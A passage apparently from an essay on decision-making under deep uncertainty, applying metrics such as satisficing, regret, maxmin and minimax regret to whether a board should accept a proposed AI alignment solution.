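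McPhail and colleagues suggest choosing a metric to suit the problem. A city that must not run out of water has a fixed standard to meet, so satisficing suits it. If the worry is spending too much on reservoirs nobody needs, regret is a better guide. The worse the consequences of failure, the more weight the planner should give to extreme scenarios. For a proposed alignment solution, this last suggestion seems to favour maxmin, but this depends on everyone knowing which outcome counts as the failure. Someone who expects a rival to cause a catastrophe during the delay would give more weight to the extreme scenarios for waiting.

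*How robust is a robust policy* recommends using several metrics together. It compares the policies that five metrics select for making Europe's energy system more sustainable, and finds it especially useful to report a policy's average performance separately from its variability. A board could likewise apply several rules to the range from 0.001 to 0.15. Maxmin favours rejecting the solution, while minimax regret favours accepting it. The verdict depends on whether the highest credible estimate is nearer to 0.09 or to 0.18, so the board would know which expert's reasoning to examine next.
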